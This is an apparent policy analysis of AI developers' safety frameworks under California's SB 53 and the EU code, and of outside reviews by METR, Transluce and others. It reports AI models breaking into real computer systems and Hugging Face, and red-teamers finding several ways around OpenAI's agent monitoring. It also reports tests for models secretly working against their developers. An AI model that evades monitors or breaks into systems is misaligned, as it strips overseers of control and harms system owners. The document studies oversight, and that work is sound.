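California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and make no materially false or misleading statements about how well they have followed it. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

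The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size matter to a large developer, but they are for violating the Act, and a developer may revise its framework without doing so.

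When a developer revises its framework, California requires a justification and the EU code requires a changelog. Zhu objects that neither requires a list of the individual commitments that changed. A company can satisfy both with a paragraph about making its safeguards "less prescriptive". Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy would show this almost automatically.

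The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI does not seem to have been penalised by early December. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its own framework.

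Another possible breach has attracted less attention. In June 2026 xAI revised its framework, weakening, removing or relocating 24 commitments, and Zhu found no published explanation of any kind. If the revision was a "material modification", California's law required xAI to justify it. The law doesn't define the term, and no court seems to have interpreted it, so it would be premature to call this a violation. But a case like this would show whether the duty to justify changes has any force.

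### Silent changes before and after the law

On the strict reading, the share of silent changes rose in 2026. It should have fallen if the duty to justify changes had made companies more open. In the three revisions completed before January 2026 that came with a published account, 92 of 153 material changes (60%) were silent, compared with 160 of 239 (67%) in the five completed afterwards.

This is very weak evidence that the law failed, and no evidence that it made things worse. The 392 changes come from only eight revisions, and one person's decision about how to write a change log can affect dozens of them. Also, Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and that group's rate drops to 64% without Microsoft and Naver.

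Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Anthropic's later revision was also a complete rewrite, which is harder to summarise than a small update. A convincing test would need several more revisions from the same companies. The overall rates for both groups also leave out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent would raise the earlier rate to 69% and the later one to 72%, narrowing the gap between them.

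### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two frameworks. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber and weapons risks, so its list of subjects is broader than that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

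SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If that framework is a separate compliance document, the requirement probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in the company's voluntary framework. The company might still face a claim for misleading the public if it broke the promise while saying it had kept it. But it could drop the promise without having to explain why to the state.

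Nathan Calvin, the advocate who criticised Anthropic in October 2026, complained that the compliance framework was weaker than the RSP and contained "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments" (quoted by Mowshowitz). That would be a serious gap, since much of the danger that worries Anthropic could arise before a model is released. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

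There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from a legal compliance framework. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, much as JBS's net zero pledge became a goal. A voluntary document lets a company promise more than the law requires. Zhu found that Anthropic also moved commitments on security audits from the RSP to its compliance framework, which may make them easier to enforce, although Anthropic did not connect the two documents in its account of the revision.

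The compliance framework's change log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changes the company describes. The framework does promise a change log with justifications within thirty days of any material update, which is slightly more than California law requires.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

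The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) compares a company's climate target with published criteria and can refuse to validate it. No outside body can likewise reject an AI company's assessment of a model's risk. Even Anthropic's promise to commission outside reviews applies only in narrow circumstances. In other cases, Williams and Freund wrote, the company would "effectively be grading its own homework".

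METR nonetheless reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026, with the company's cooperation. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for these assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. SBTi charges companies for validation. METR therefore has less financial reason than SBTi to please the companies it reviews, but it can't do this work if they stop giving it access.

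METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and in May METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that accounted for those changes. The outside criticism led Anthropic to correct the report, but not to change what it did with the model.

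In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's August assessment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing internal examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

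METR had much better access for its next assessment, but the result was harder for outsiders to check. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers must largely trust its judgment of that evidence.

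In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for auditing. Auditors check standardised claims by settled methods, and neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She worries that people are planning verification before anyone knows what evidence it would require. SBTi's reviewers can at least calculate whether a target cuts emissions by 4.2 percentage points a year.

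METR's November review may still have affected what Anthropic admitted. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged that the company had plausibly crossed its research threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It had already warned them that this might be imminent, so METR's review was at most one influence on the admission.

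Preparing for a reviewer can also reveal problems before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff discovered the set while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

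Other failures can go on for a long time without outsiders noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats until April 2026. The public learned of the lapse from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one of the disclosures that replaced the pause commitment. That supports Anthropic's argument that disclosure has value, but the company did not fully apply one of its best-known safeguards for eleven months, and nobody outside could have known.

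### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has also loosened its control over reviewers, though by less than it promised. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later the company published its own principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

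The pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their roles. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

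Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, citing the founder of another safety research group, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's assessors and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wanted to report a broken promise would therefore have trouble doing so through the assessors.

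| | SBTi validation | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | METR's donors | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing and workspace |
| What the reviewer sees | The target and data the company submits | Extensive internal data | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | SBTi publishes approved targets | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on unreleased models |
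| What the reviewer can do about a bad result | Refuse validation | Publish its conclusion | Publish its conclusion and go to a board committee |

Transluce's findings could affect whether a model is released. It will give them in full to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and under the Preparedness Framework the board can reverse a decision to release a model. But the committee doesn't have to act on them, and Transluce can't tell the public what it found in an unreleased model.

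OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. But by the standard used for other pledges, Altman's promise had slipped within about two months. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House commitment that OpenAI also signed in September, but he notes that the announcement cited that commitment and left out Altman's stronger one.

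Outside testing has sometimes been followed by a change in practice. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported in October that they had found several ways around it, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It had other reasons to make this change after its models broke into Hugging Face, so the change cannot be attributed to the testing alone. No outside review seems to have stopped or delayed a release yet.

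### The cost of slipping

The sixth prediction was that companies would face little penalty when their pledges slipped. The best test so far is Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026, the most prominent weakening of any AI safety framework.

Investors did not visibly object to the change. In November, nine months after it, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record. A serious commercial cost would be hard to reconcile with that sale, though demand for the company's models might have hidden a modest one. Jiang and colleagues compared companies before and after they missed climate targets, but nobody has done the same for AI developers before and after their revisions.

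The damage to Anthropic's reputation was more noticeable. Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments, and eight months later Amodei was still defending the change in public. Yet in July the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade of any developer. Critics can lower their opinion of a company, but customers who want the most capable model have few other developers to choose from, and those developers have made weaker promises or loosened their own.

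The account based on sincere concern predicted that staff would protest or resign over unjustified changes. When OpenAI denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, both of the team's leaders left and one criticised the company publicly. No comparable departure has been clearly linked to Anthropic's February revision. Employees may have accepted the reasons for it, or objected in private. Staff who own shares in a company about to go public also have a strong financial reason to stay.

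The prediction therefore holds for commercial penalties and only partly for reputational ones. This result does little to show which explanation is right, because a change that most people considered justified would also have gone largely unpunished. OpenAI's retreat from employee-like access may be more informative, since the company cited no new discovery to explain it. So far, the retreat has brought OpenAI some critical press coverage. If the assessments in early 2027 are no broader than the pilot and the other developers still treat OpenAI as having met its commitments, it will be hard to argue that outside scrutiny creates serious consequences for rewriting this kind of promise.
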